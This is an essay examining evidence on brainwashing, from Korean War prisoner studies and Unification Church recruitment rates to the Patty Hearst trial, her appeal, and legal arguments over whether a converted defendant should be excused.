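Schein called the indoctrination program a dramatic failure because it swayed so few soldiers. A low success rate means less, though, if the captors stopped trying. In *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, a history dissertation on the prisoners of both sides, Qu (2023) argues that they more or less did. Declassified Chinese documents show that the political officers had expected American workers whom Wall Street had tricked into fighting and who would be glad to learn the truth. Instead, they found that many of the prisoners rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist indoctrination. By about mid-1951 the officers had concluded that converting the Americans was futile and turned to controlling them.

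In Qu's account they did this by separating the prisoners from one another and getting them to police and punish themselves. This may explain why men had to criticize themselves in public for spitting in the wrong place, which would teach them little about Marxism but would help a few guards keep a company in order. Qu's account also supports Schein's impression that thought reform was incidental in Korea and that the Chinese mostly wanted propaganda.

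The finding makes the soldiers weaker evidence that people are hard to convert. A few months of crude teaching converted almost none of these hungry and suspicious men, but we cannot tell what would have happened if the Chinese had persisted with better teachers and small cells, as they did in Peking. The evidence still has some value, since the officers gave up because the prisoners were not responding.

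Qu finds that the Americans likewise tried to turn their Chinese prisoners into "democratic citizens", also decided in 1951 that this was futile, and then relied on crude violence to keep control. The strongest opposition came from the Paoge, a traditional Chinese secret society. Prisoners in both sets of camps resisted by holding on to a loyalty that neither government had given them.

### Lifton's civilians

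The civilian prisoners went through the full program of thought reform. Lifton interviewed 25 of them: thirteen missionaries, with the rest businessmen, journalists, physicians, scholars, a sea captain and a housewife. He met most of them in Hong Kong within days of their release, and typically interviewed each one eight or nine times, for two hours at a time, in under three weeks. He saw many of them again in Europe or America three or four years later. His is the only one of these studies to follow a whole range of cases over time.

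All 25 civilians had confessed to something. Dr. Vincent was the quickest, taking two days to invent a spy ring. Father Luca, who had promised himself before his arrest that he would say nothing false, held out for about two weeks. The prisons therefore got compliance from everyone in this group, whereas only about half of the Americans pressured to confess to germ warfare did so. Much of the difference is probably due to the civilians' years in prison and to their cellmates.

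Lifton sorted his subjects by what they said and felt when they came out. Fifteen were "obviously confused". They acknowledged that prison had affected them and were trying to work out what they believed. One of them, Vincent, wondered whether to look for work through a Communist party in Europe. He missed the prison, where life had been simple and he had felt secure.

Eight were "apparent resisters", who were denouncing thought reform when they crossed the border. Lifton admired them but found that they had resisted less than they claimed. One was an elderly Belgian bishop who attributed the Communists' power to demons. In his first weeks in prison he had begun to think that there might be some imperialism in him. He recovered when he decided that the real target was his Church, and from then on he silently translated the lessons into Catholic terms, replacing the state with God. A few years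 later he was telling audiences a story, which Lifton knew to be untrue, about a clever prisoner who had always outwitted his captors.

The remaining two were "apparent converts". One was a Canadian teacher in her thirties whom Lifton calls Jane Darrow, the daughter of missionaries in China. After more than four years in prison she told reporters that the Chinese had been right to arrest her. Her account helps separate compliance from conversion, because she began by pretending to be progressive, as other prisoners did. Unlike most of them, she could not stand the dishonesty. Her parents had brought her up to think of lying as the worst thing about herself. She tried to make the act sincere, and it increasingly became so.

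Even so, she never managed to think of herself as a spy, and she dealt with this by thinking less about her own case and more about Chinese society. By the time she reached Hong Kong, she had decided not to mention her chains. Three months later, in Canada, she was having doubts. An older friend listened to her for hours, arguing little but occasionally pointing out an inconsistency in what the Communists said. Another friend, a former prisoner who had kept his new beliefs, made her feel guilty for wavering. She expected to end up as a left-wing liberal, roughly where she had started.

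The other convert, a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon, stayed changed for longer. When Lifton first met him, three and a half years after his release, he was living among priests who disagreed with him, and he still praised the prison's methods and played down its brutality. He said that only religion had kept him from following the Communist Party without reservation. He became less opposed to General de Gaulle's return to power in France after learning that Moscow was not against it. But in prison he had refused to let the Party decide religious questions, so he did not count himself a Communist.

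### Three or four years later

By the follow-up, Lifton considered only one of the 25, Simon, a successful convert. There might be one or two more among the scores of other released Westerners he had heard about. Most of his subjects had become harsher critics of Communism than before their arrest. He thought prison thought reform had failed in its aim of winning Westerners over.

One in 25 is 4 percent, but that estimate is very uncertain. Even if Lifton had picked his subjects at random from all released Westerners, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 20 percent. But he found them through personal introductions in Hong Kong, and the people most likely to be converts were the least likely to talk to him. Three apparent converts came through while he was there. Two refused to discuss their experiences with him, and he could not interview the third, Simon, until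 much later. The Chinese were also still holding a number of Westerners.

Schein's account of the Americans who came out of prison under Communist influence allows for more lasting change. Several changed their minds once they were home, and several others wavered between the two sides. Several more still believed that they had committed the crimes in their confessions and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. They had built the change around principles such as unselfishness, which Communism shares with other moral systems, so they could keep it without becoming Communists. Lifton noticed that the Chinese held Americans longer than other Westerners and probably pressed them harder, which could explain part of the difference between the two accounts. It is hard to say how many people converted, because someone who kept the guilt but dropped the politics counts as a convert only under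 some definitions.

Lifton also claimed that nobody who had been through prison thought reform ever completely got rid of the picture it gave them of the world and themselves. Part of his evidence was that four years later people were still afraid of falling under anyone's total control, and many were still preoccupied with what they had confessed. One priest spent nearly two hours describing a perfect adjustment to life in Europe, then admitted that for months after his release he had thought of suicide whenever he saw a stairway. Many of his subjects also said the experience had made them more sensitive and more confident with other people. Lifton compared this to the well-being that people often report after surviving severe stress of any kind.

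Other parts of the claim rest on influences that Lifton called unconscious, which are much harder to check. On his reading, a man who praised his captors showed the influence of thought reform, and so did a man who denounced them too loudly. It is difficult to see what a subject could have said to count as free of it. Years in a cell followed by deportation would also cause fear, guilt and grief at losing a life in China, whether or not anyone had tried to change the prisoner's beliefs.

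There is no comparable figure for the Chinese population, the program's main target. Lifton's fifteen Chinese subjects had all left for Hong Kong, and he described them as thought reform's failures, so they cannot show how often it worked. Schein could only say that its effects on the population were uneven. Visitors saw conformity everywhere, but when Mao invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign, there was a burst of it.

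### People who could leave

None of the prison studies has a count of everyone exposed to the persuasion, including those who never came to a researcher's notice. The sociologist Eileen Barker got such a count for the Unification Church. Many people in the 1970s accused the church, whose members were called Moonies, of brainwashing recruits. The church approached her because it was unhappy that scholars were relying on a former member and the press. Barker (2011) recalls that it took about two years to get access on her terms, which were independent funding and a complete list of the British members. BRIN, a catalogue of British surveys on religion, lists the questionnaires she collected in 1978 and 1979 from 224 members, 217 people at the church's workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one.

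Guests at these workshops were never alone. Members showered them with attention and compliments, and Barker herself received a rose as the "beautiful person of the weekend". According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10 percent of those who got as far as a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. These figures are based on about a thousand guests, so chance alone would move the 4 percent by only about one point either way.

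A rate of 4 percent is far too low for a technique that is supposed to be irresistible, since the same weekend left the great majority of guests as they were. But it is a lot of people to take up a new full-time way of life after starting with one weekend, and hardly any ordinary church could match it. Unlike the soldiers in Korea, the guests had chosen to come, and some were no doubt looking for something of the kind. Barker's workshops were also in the London area, and the rate may not hold for the movement's American camp at Boonville, California, which had a reputation for more systematic and more effective recruiting.

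The match with Lifton's one convert in 25 is a coincidence. His subjects had spent years in a cell, Barker's had spent a weekend in a workshop, and the two researchers counted different things. The rate at which people drifted away does carry over. About six in ten of the guests who joined the Unification Church for more than a week were no longer full-time members two years later, although they had joined without being locked up and had gone on living among fellow believers.

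## What happened at Patty Hearst's trial?

Early in 1976 Lifton and Louis Jolyon West, another psychiatrist who had studied prisoners of the Chinese, testified in San Francisco in defense of Patricia Hearst, whom a handful of American radicals had kidnapped. Hearst admitted that she had carried a gun in a bank robbery, but her lawyers said that her kidnappers would have killed her if she had refused. The psychiatrists had the harder job of explaining why she had stayed with the kidnappers for another seventeen months and had once opened fire to help two of them get away.

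### From the kidnapping to the arrest

On the evening of February 4, 1974, three armed members of the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA) broke into an apartment in Berkeley, California, and drove off with Hearst in the trunk of a car. She was a 19-year-old student and the granddaughter of newspaper magnate William Randolph Hearst. Donald DeFreeze, who had escaped from a California prison the year before, led the SLA under the name Cinque. According to Famous Trials, a website of trial histories and transcripts, the group wanted to close prisons and end monogamy and capitalism.

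The kidnappers shut her in a closet that she described, in an affidavit after her arrest, as five or six feet long and about three feet wide. She said she spent several days in it bound and blindfolded and could not eat for about ten days. In mid-March they tied her into a garbage can, drove her to an apartment in San Francisco and put her in another closet. Time reported that she spent a total of 57 days in the closets. She later testified that during this period members of the group abused her physically and sexually, interrogated her at length and made her record messages.

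The public followed the case through those recordings. On the first, in February, she sounded frightened and asked her father to do what the SLA wanted, and he gave about $2 million for a food giveaway. On a tape of April 3 she said the SLA had offered her a choice between going free and joining, and that she had "chosen to stay and fight" under the name Tania. At the trial she testified that some weeks before the offer, DeFreeze had told her the group's "war council" was thinking of either killing her or keeping her with them, and that when he later said she could go home, she did not believe him.

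Twelve days after that tape, on April 15, the SLA robbed a branch of the Hibernia Bank in San Francisco. Security cameras filmed Hearst with a carbine. She announced herself as Tania and ordered customers to the floor. The robbers shot two bystanders and took about $10,690. In a recording made public on April 24, Hearst said it was ridiculous to think she had been brainwashed.

The group then moved to Los Angeles. On May 16 a clerk at Mel's Sporting Goods caught William Harris, a member of the group, shoplifting. Hearst, waiting alone in a vehicle across the street, fired at the store, and Harris and his wife Emily escaped. The three stole a van the same day and took its owner, a high school student named Thomas Matthews, with them.

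The next day the police surrounded a house where most of the SLA was staying. Six members died in the gunfight and fire, including DeFreeze and William Wolfe, and Hearst watched it live on television. In a June recording she mourned Wolfe as the gentlest man she had ever known. She went with the Harrises to New York, Pennsylvania and Las Vegas, then returned to California. Police and federal agents arrested her in San Francisco on September 18, 1975, and she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla" when she was booked into jail.

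### What her lawyers claimed

Weeks before the trial, Hearst's lead lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, had to notify the court of any defense based on her mental condition. He replied that the only defense to the robbery charge would be "physical coercion and threats of fear and death", meaning that she had obeyed someone who held a gun to her head. He expressly rejected an insanity plea. Popular accounts usually describe her plea as a brainwashing defense, but Bailey's wording was more careful.

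He had good reason to choose duress. Before the trial, Time's *Was She Brainwashed?* reported that Justice Department officials knew of no federal case in which a brainwashing defense had succeeded. Duress was an established excuse. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her conviction in *United States v. Hearst* (1977). The opinion defines duress as a well-grounded fear of imminent death or serious injury unless the defendant obeys, with no opportunity to escape. Once she offers substantial evidence of this, the prosecution must prove that she did not act under duress.

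The prosecution had a great deal of evidence about what Hearst did after the robbery. A threat from DeFreeze could explain her few minutes in the bank, but it was a poor explanation for her conduct in the summer of 1975, when he had been dead for a year. Bailey's defense team therefore used coercive persuasion to account for the later months and for her recorded statements that she had joined the SLA willingly.

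The government tried to exclude the psychiatrists' testimony. It argued that bank robbery requires only general intent, which the jury can infer from the act itself, so evidence of reduced mental capacity is irrelevant. In *United States v. Hearst* (1976), Judge Oliver Carter accepted that statement of the law but held that the defense was offering the testimony for another purpose, to explain how kidnapping, long confinement and abuse might have affected Hearst's state of mind, so far as that bore on coercion or duress. He thought the subject was beyond the common experience of most jurors, who could accept or reject what the experts said.

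Judge Carter's February 26 order admitted the psychiatric testimony without recognizing a new defense. It imprecisely described the question for the experts as whether the captors' treatment of Hearst could have deprived her of general intent. Duress does not negate intent, since someone who obeys at gunpoint still intends the act. However the jurors understood this point, they could acquit Hearst because of the psychiatric evidence only if it persuaded them that she had robbed the bank out of fear.

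### The experts for the defense

West chaired the psychiatry department at UCLA and had studied 59 Air Force officers whom the Chinese had put through a conversion program during the Korean War. He became a witness for Hearst's defense after Judge Carter had appointed him and three others, in the autumn of 1975, to determine whether she was fit to stand trial. West interviewed her for 23 hours and, with the psychologist Margaret Singer, wrote a report of more than 130 pages that raised doubts about her fitness. Carter read it and found her competent.

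Time's *Battle over Patty's Mind* summarizes West's testimony. He called her experience a classic example of coercive persuasion, in which she had to win the SLA's acceptance or die. He said constant fear, isolation and political harangues had reduced her to a childlike dependence on her captors. She had also "dissociated", or separated her actions from her own personality, and she talked about the robbery as if reconstructing a dream. West found no evidence that she had ever believed the SLA's doctrines. He said that at Mel's she had done what the group had conditioned her to do, and he emphasized that she asked the Harrises afterward, "Did I do it right?"

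He also had intelligence test results. Time reported that Hearst had scored about 130 at school, but only 109 when he examined her, and 129 by the trial. The drop is the best evidence in the case that something had gone badly wrong with her, since it does not depend on believing her story. But he tested her in the autumn of 1975, just after a frightening arrest, so the drop is weak evidence about her condition in April 1974.

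David Bancroft, an assistant prosecutor, found a weakness in West's method, which treated it as significant both when Hearst complained of her treatment by the SLA and when she did not. Lifton's study of the civilians has the same weakness. Bancroft also asked how West knew that the SLA had deprived Hearst of sleep, when his report mentioned only one night when they woke her. West replied that it was an educated guess.

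Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, specialized in detecting when subjects were trying to deceive their examiners. He said he had deliberately led Hearst toward inaccurate answers that would have pleased him, but she had not given them. He concluded that she "simply did not lie". After the prosecution objected, Judge Carter reminded the jurors that they had to decide that for themselves. Orne conceded that she might have fooled him, but thought the evidence that she had not was overwhelming. He said he had otherwise seen her condition, a traumatic neurosis, only in returned prisoners of war.

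Lifton told the jury that people who have suffered physical and psychological abuse become extremely eager to comply in order to survive. He also testified that Hearst had not composed the messages she recorded. He based his opinion partly on West's taped interviews with her, so the two men's agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

All three compared Hearst to prisoners of war, and her time in the closets resembles the early weeks of a Chinese interrogation. Her later months resemble the prison studies much less. Dr. Vincent's cellmates watched him all day for years, and prisoners like him never had a gun or the chance to walk away, as Hearst did.

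### The experts for the prosecution

Joel Fort, a San Francisco physician who had testified in more than 200 criminal cases, told the jurors that psychiatrists tend to treat a defendant as a patient. He doubted that anyone could say what Hearst had been thinking so long before her first interview. According to Famous Trials, he described her as an amoral young woman who thought that rules did not apply to her, and said that such aimless people drift until some ideology sticks to them. He concluded that she had robbed the bank "as a voluntary member of the SLA".

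Harry Kozol, a psychiatrist who directed a Massachusetts center for sexually dangerous offenders, called Hearst a rebel in search of a cause. He testified that she had entered the bank of her own free will. He claimed that she had adopted the statements on the tapes, but not that she had composed them.

Diane Johnson, who wrote about the trial for The New York Review of Books, thought much less of Fort and Kozol than of the defense's professors. Fort had no certification in psychiatry and had been equally ready to testify for the other side. A former colleague of Kozol's testified that Kozol had insulted the Hearsts before he saw the defendant, which Kozol denied. These are fair reasons to discount their opinions of her character. They don't affect Fort's objection about the gap in time, which applied equally to his own conclusion, because no expert had met Hearst until she had been with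 the SLA for over a year and a half.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed about the kind of person who might join the SLA. Lifton told a reporter for Time's *Is Brainwashing an Excuse?* that the young people most open to brainwashing combined strong hopes for social change with guilt over how they had lived. Kozol's description of Hearst as a rebel in search of a cause could fit the same kind of person. The prosecution took her discontent as a sign that she had chosen the SLA, while on Lifton's view it might have made her easier to coerce. Much of the trial dealt with evidence that she had quarreled with nuns and had doubts about her engagement, but the jury could not tell from this which side was right.

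### Could she have been both coerced and persuaded?

Arens (1983), in *Psychiatric Credibility in the Patricia Hearst Case*, blamed the verdict on a conflict between the defense's two theories, duress and coercive persuasion, rather than on the experts' lack of credibility. Duress assumes a reasonable person who sees that she will die unless she commits the crime and makes a sound judgment to commit it. Coercive persuasion, as the defense presented it, required that Hearst's captors had impaired her perceptions so badly that she retreated into fantasy. To accept both theories, the jury had to believe that she saw her situation accurately and also that she was unable to.

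The defense could not easily argue that Hearst robbed the bank out of fear in April and lost her own judgment only afterward. Her 57 days in the closets came before the robbery, so if they changed her, they had done so by then. According to Famous Trials, Bailey may also have feared that admitting a willing conversion after the robbery would expose her to conviction for the shooting at Mel's. He ended up arguing that she was not a free agent at any point before her arrest.

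West's testimony offered another way to reconcile the two claims. He said that Hearst repeated the SLA's phrases without believing them, which is compliance rather than conversion. This made her more like Biderman's airmen, who learned a part, than Schein's prisoners, who came to see themselves as their cellmates did. A captive who only complies can plead duress. But West also said that she was dissociated and as dependent as a child, and he needed this to explain her actions at Mel's, where nobody was pointing a gun at her. That explanation made her less like the person the law of duress describes, who obeys because she understands a threat.

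Arens's contrast is a little too sharp, because a person with impaired judgment can still be right about a danger. Hearst's captors had kidnapped her at gunpoint and talked of killing her, so her fear was well grounded whether or not she was thinking clearly. The harder question was whether she acted out of that fear in the bank. Here the two theories do conflict, because the more completely the SLA had changed her, the less it needed to threaten her.

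Hearst testified that she had lived under continual threats of death for nineteen months, and that everything she had written or recorded in favor of the SLA was false and forced. She did not claim that her mind had changed, so the jurors had to reconcile her account of terror with the psychiatrists' account of dependence and dissociation. Fort had raised this problem in a statement to reporters. One question he wanted them to ask about a special defense was whether it was "logically inconsistent with other claimed defenses".

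### Why the months after the robbery mattered so much

Bailey wanted the jury to think about the kidnapping, the closets and the bank, but in mid-February Carter refused to suppress the statements Hearst had made after the robbery. *Patty Hearst Trial*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes his finding that she had made them "voluntarily". He also let the jury hear what she had done in Los Angeles, although she was not on trial for it.

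In his closing argument the chief prosecutor, James Browning, called the shooting at Mel's the most important circumstantial evidence against Hearst. She had testified that she lived in terror of the Harrises and fired by reflex. According to Time's *The Verdict on Patty*, Browning pointed out that she had fired one gun, dropped it, picked it up, emptied it and then fired a second. He asked the jurors whether they could believe she did this to free the people who had forced her to rob a bank a month before. Matthews, the student whose van she and the Harrises stole, said she had been in the van with him while the Harrises were outside, and had neither run away nor given him a message.

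Browning also pointed out that the SLA had let Hearst stand guard at night with a carbine and had given her a full ninth of the bank's money. He cited a manuscript she had worked on with the Harrises, which described how she came to sympathize with the group and asked to join. Hearst said that the Harrises had supplied the outline and that she wrote what they wanted. Two days after her arrest, the jail recorded her telling a childhood friend, Patricia Tobin, that she was angry at having been caught and that her politics had changed. Hearst said she had talked that way because she was afraid of Emily Harris, who was in the next cell.

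Each of her explanations is possible, but she needed many of them, and nearly all depended on her word. The police had also found a small stone monkey in her purse, a gift from William Wolfe. Hearst had testified that Wolfe raped her and that she hated him. Asked why she had kept his present for more than a year after his death, she said she liked art. Because she denied any attachment to Wolfe, the monkey looked like proof that she was lying. It would have fitted the defense's case quite well if the defense had conceded that a frightened captive might become attached to one of her captors.

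She also refused to talk about most of her last year in hiding. Browning had a floor plan of a bank and notes in her handwriting, and he wanted to ask her about other robberies. Any answer could have led to new charges, so she invoked her Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate herself 42 times in front of the jury.

### The verdict

In his closing argument, Bailey conceded that Hearst had robbed the bank and asked the jurors whether they would have done the same to stay alive, or whether it had been her duty to die rather than commit a felony. Carter then instructed the jurors that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Hearst had intentionally taken part. Duress or coercion could excuse her, but only if the compulsion was "present and immediate" and she had a well-founded fear of death or bodily injury, with no possible escape.

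The judge's instructions left little room for a defense of coercive persuasion. A juror who accepted West's account could still find that Hearst faced no immediate threat at the moment of the robbery, or that she had passed up a way out. Johnson wrote that the judge had in effect told the jury to ignore the defense. That goes too far, because jurors could still acquit if they thought the SLA might have shot her in the bank, but it is closer to the truth if her defense is understood as brainwashing.

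On March 20, 1976, after about twelve hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Hearst of armed robbery and of using a firearm to commit a felony. The court sentenced her to seven years on the first count and two on the second, to run at the same time. Some jurors explained the verdict to reporters. One said that Bailey had made him accept or reject "the whole package", and that the shooting at Mel's did not fit with her being a passive captive. Another thought she had lied throughout and that no woman would keep a love token from a man who had raped her. A third found her refusals to answer a "real shocker".

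The remark about the package supports part of Arens's diagnosis. The defense had tied a fairly strong claim about the bank robbery in April to a much weaker one about the following seventeen months, and at least one juror abandoned the stronger claim because of the weaker one.

### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit said the appeal raised no novel issues. Its judges ruled on whether Carter had run the trial lawfully, but did not decide for themselves whether Hearst had acted out of fear.

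The judges reasoned that a court may not use other crimes to show that a defendant is the criminal type, but may use them to show her state of mind. Hearst's lawyers objected that the shooting and van theft in Los Angeles were nothing like a bank robbery. The judges answered that the crimes did not need to be similar, because the evidence suggested that she had willingly committed crimes with the same people only a month after the robbery.

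Her lawyers also argued that the robbery had made her a fugitive, so she might have acted willingly in May even though the SLA had forced her in April. The judges called this hypothesis "highly speculative" and said that the jury was entitled to reject it. But it had some support from Ulysses Hall, a prison friend of DeFreeze, who had testified that DeFreeze neither wanted to kill Hearst nor dared to release her, and planned to expose her in the robbery so that she would have to stay. Bailey had told the jury much the same, pointing out that the robbers stood her in front of the cameras and had her give her name. Still, Carter could reasonably let the jury hear the evidence and weigh both explanations, which was all the judges had to decide.

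The prosecution had introduced this evidence before Hearst presented a defense. The judges held that even if this was a mistake, it did her no harm, because she had already announced a duress defense and had no other. When they reconsidered the point in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Patricia Campbell Hearst* (1978), they added that she could have kept the evidence out only by abandoning that "sole defense".

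On Hearst's 42 refusals to answer, the judges held that a defendant who testifies gives up the right to silence on matters reasonably related to her testimony. Hearst had claimed that she acted under threat from her kidnapping to her arrest, so the prosecution could ask about all of that time. At a hearing earlier in the trial, Carter had said that a defendant never waives the right by taking the stand, but he later ruled the opposite. The judges acknowledged that he had misstated the law, but did not believe that she had testified because of it. They wrote that her only hope was to tell her story, since the robbery was on film.

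The remaining points were about what the jury could hear. The judges approved the use of the Tobin recording because the jail had made it under a security policy. They upheld Carter's refusal to let Singer testify that Hearst's speech patterns showed she had not composed the SLA tapes. The prosecution had never claimed that she had, and the issue was whether she meant what she read. They also upheld the admission of Fort's and Kozol's opinions on whether she acted voluntarily, since her own experts had told the jury that the SLA coerced her.

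### The case that the courts wronged her

Hearst's supporters had complaints beyond those the Ninth Circuit rejected. Johnson argued in April 1976 that the government would not normally have rushed to prosecute the least culpable robber, whom the others had kidnapped seventy days before the robbery. Nobody had yet charged the Harrises with the kidnapping. She thought prosecutors were afraid of seeming to favor a rich family and hoped to turn Hearst into a witness. She also wrote that DeFreeze seemed to have kept his gun pointed at Hearst throughout the robbery, and that the government had at first suppressed a photograph of another robber's gun pointing at her. This is the strongest evidence for duress, and it doesn't depend on psychiatry.

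Johnson also complained that the jury held Hearst to a stricter standard than the Army applied to its captured soldiers. The comparison is partly fair, since courts-martial convicted very few of the prisoners who came home from Korea. But those men were usually accused of informing or making propaganda, while Hearst had carried a gun in a robbery in which her companions shot two people.

In a letter to the same magazine, West blamed the prosecution for keeping from the jury both his report and his recordings of the early interviews, which he thought showed her "total absence of criminal intent". The appeals judges partly answered this complaint by noting that Carter had refused to let the defense play all of the disputed recording, which ran for an hour and 45 minutes, but had not stopped the witnesses from reading out the important parts. In a later exchange of letters with Johnson, Bancroft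 wrote that a psychiatrist whom a jury disbelieves should consider that he may be wrong. Johnson replied that an expert has no reason to change his view because twelve people without his training rejected it. She was right that a verdict is not a scientific finding, but the jurors had also watched Hearst under cross-examination, and West's training did not equip him to settle whether her answers were believable.

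Rebecca Lemov, one of the more recent writers who take Hearst's side, regards Hearst's conduct after her confinement in closets as something severe trauma can cause rather than a sign of hidden sympathies. Psychiatrists did not yet have the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder in 1976, which may be partly why West and Orne had to explain her condition by analogy with prisoners of war. The diagnosis would have made it easier to describe her as injured, but the jury would still have had to decide whether she was acting from fear when she walked into the bank.

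President Jimmy Carter commuted Hearst's sentence in February 1979, after she had served about 22 months, and President Bill Clinton pardoned her on his last day in office in January 2001. Neither act overturned the jury's verdict, since a president can show mercy without deciding that a conviction was wrong.

The jury decided only that the government had disproved duress. Hearst never asked the court to excuse her on the ground that her captors had changed her beliefs, so no court ruled on whether that would be a defense, and legal scholars took up the question afterward. Her conviction is therefore compatible with very different accounts of her. She may have joined the SLA because she liked its ideas, or gone along out of a general dread that was real but not immediate enough to count legally as duress. Or her captors may have converted her by April 15 by confining her in closets, in which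 case she entered the bank willingly because of what they had done to her, and the jury, on Carter's instructions, had to convict her. In 2002 she told the television interviewer Larry King that the SLA had brainwashed her. Browning did not believe it. He reasoned, as quoted in Cultic Studies Review (2002), that the jury had decided nobody forced her.

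## Should the law excuse a brainwashed defendant?

Suppose the SLA really had converted Hearst while it held her in closets, so that by April 15, 1974, she wanted to rob the bank. Legal scholars have argued about such a defendant since 1978. Some think the law should not hold her responsible for an intention her captors gave her. Others reply that nobody chooses where their intentions come from, so a converted robber is as guilty as any other.

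### Why the existing defenses fit badly

If Hearst had been converted to her captors' cause, a mens rea defense would not help her. Robbery requires an intent to take the money, and she would have had it. The prosecution does not have to show how she formed that intent.

Duress is not a much better defense. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *5.7 Duress, Coercion, or Compulsion (Legal Excuse)*, revised in March 2026, still requires a "present, immediate, or impending" threat, much as the judge did at Hearst's trial. The prosecution had to disprove duress at that trial in 1976, but since a 2006 Supreme Court decision a federal defendant usually has to prove it herself. According to the court's comment on the instruction, long abuse by a partner may bear on whether a defendant's fear was well grounded. That could help a captive who sees danger where a stranger would see none, but a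 captive who has come to share her captors' beliefs isn't acting from fear. *Losing Your Head in the Washer* (Emory, 2010) points out that the coercion usually comes at the start of brainwashing and the crimes come later, when the threats may have stopped.

The Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962 that many American states have drawn on, defines duress more broadly. It covers a person coerced "by the use of, or a threat to use, unlawful force" that someone of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. The threat need not be immediate, and the words "use of" can cover past force. A prisoner left unable to refuse an order after months of beatings might therefore have a defense, even if nobody threatened him that day. This defense suits someone whose will has been broken better than someone who has been persuaded, and Schein and his colleagues insisted that the prisoners they studied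 had not been broken.

The insanity defense requires a mental disease. Most states still use a test from the English *M'Naghten* case of 1843, under which the disease must have kept the defendant from knowing what she was doing or that it was wrong. The Model Penal Code also excuses someone whose disease left her without "substantial capacity" to obey the law. A brainwashed convert can plan, give reasons and drive a getaway car, and she normally knows that robbery is a crime.

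### The soldiers who came home to a trial

Military courts faced this question long before Hearst. Like the 21 Americans who went to China, corporals Edward Dickenson and Claude Batchelor at first refused to go home from Korea, but they changed their minds and came back. The Army court-martialed both for collaborating. Dickenson got ten years, and Batchelor got a life sentence that the Army later reduced.

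The Court of Military Appeals upheld Batchelor's conviction in 1956. In a passage quoted in *Disloyalty among Men in Arms* (Hillman, 2004), the judges accepted that "all men cannot stand firm" against torture, starvation or psychological mistreatment. But they found that Batchelor had "weakened when others stood fast" and that the record did not show such treatment had compelled him. They therefore left open the possibility of excusing a prisoner whom mistreatment had compelled, and they judged compulsion partly by comparing Batchelor with the men around him.

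Comparing a defendant with others who held out under the same treatment makes sense for duress, which depends on what a reasonably firm person could have resisted. It is a poor test of conversion, because if a method converts one prisoner in a hundred, the resistance of the other 99 does not show that the one who converted had a real choice.

According to Hillman, the military tried only 14 of about 4,000 returned prisoners for their conduct in the camps and convicted 11. All 14 were Army soldiers. She argues that prosecutors mostly went after young men whom their fellow prisoners disliked, while many others who had behaved similarly went free. Time reported before Hearst's trial that military tribunals had acquitted some prisoners who claimed they had been brainwashed. But with only three acquittals, it is hard to tell how much that claim mattered.

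Hillman finds the brainwashing explanation convincing "at its core", because most soldiers who became Communists in the camps were trying to survive or to live a little better. Ferzan, in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered* (2018), objects that this conflates duress with brainwashing. Ferzan is right, because a man who praises Marx in order to eat is complying, and any excuse he needs is something like duress. The harder case is a man who would still praise Marx if he had enough to eat.

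### An intention that belongs to someone else

In *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind* (1978), the law professor Richard Delgado proposed a new defense for this harder case. It would cover a person forced to give up his beliefs for a rigid system through isolation, exhaustion, guilt and group pressure. Such a defendant knows what he is doing and feels that the decision is his own. Delgado argued that he does have criminal intent, but that the law should not count it as his because his captors "superimposed" it.

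This claim is about who is to blame for a mental state, and it does not deny that the mental state exists. Delgado defended it partly by pointing to doctrines that already relieve people of liability in similar settings. The strength of the argument depends on how similar the settings are, and some of the obvious comparisons are not very close.

If a courier delivers a bomb that he believes is a cake, the law treats the sender as the bomber and the courier as an innocent tool, but only because the courier doesn't intend to harm anyone. Hypnosis seems closer to brainwashing. The Model Penal Code lists conduct under hypnosis among involuntary acts because the hypnotized person's movements are not the product of his own effort or determination, whereas a brainwashed person may be very determined.

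Secret drugging is closer still, because the victim can still act with intent. Ferzan discusses Barry Kingston, an Englishman who was secretly drugged by a blackmailer and then sexually assaulted a boy. Experts thought that he would not have done it sober, but that he knew what he was doing and had not completely lost control. The House of Lords refused him an excuse in 1994. If Kingston's intent counted as his own even though a blackmailer helped cause it, Delgado needs a reason to treat intent caused by captors differently. He could say that the drug only released a desire Kingston already had, while the captors created a new one. That is a real difference, but the defense would then depend entirely on showing that the desire was new.

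Entrapment is probably the best analogy. In federal law, a defendant goes free if government agents planted the disposition to commit the crime in someone who did not already have it. The defendant has the intent, but its origin still matters. However, the defense exists to stop the police from manufacturing crimes, so a defendant whose friend talked him into the same crime cannot use it. Entrapment therefore shows that courts can inquire into the origin of an intent, but not that they should do so when private kidnappers planted it.

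### How would a jury know?

The defense needs a way to tell a planted intent from an ordinary change of mind. Delgado offered criteria for deciding when a transfer of mens rea has occurred. A jury could weigh how the influence worked, how abruptly the defendant changed, whether the crime served the captor, and whether she gave up the new outlook once she was free.

Each kind of evidence is informative but can mislead. Hearst changed within weeks and robbed a bank for her kidnappers. She disowned the SLA after her arrest, but by then she was facing prison and had good reason to do so whether or not she had ever believed in it. Jane Darrow, the Canadian teacher Lifton interviewed, would be a difficult case on any such test, because her change grew out of a pretense that she decided to make sincere, and her new views were not very far from the left-wing liberalism she had started with.

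Another objection to the defense is that even intense thought reform cannot turn a law-abiding person into a criminal unless he is already predisposed to crime. Emory reports that Delgado considered this objection and answered that the psychologists and psychiatrists most familiar with thought reform believed virtually anyone could be induced to commit crimes in a totally controlled environment. That claim goes well beyond what the prison studies found. Lifton's 25 civilians all confessed to something, but falsely confessing to please a judge is very different from committing a violent crime with conviction, and most of the 25 left prison without lasting Communist beliefs.

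Delgado replied to the objection that the science was unsettled by saying that the insanity defense had also come into the law before doctors agreed on a model of mental illness. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't fully settle the objection. The law did not need an agreed theory of insanity because jurors could see that some defendants were out of their minds, whereas they cannot see in the same way that a calm and articulate defendant has someone else's intentions.

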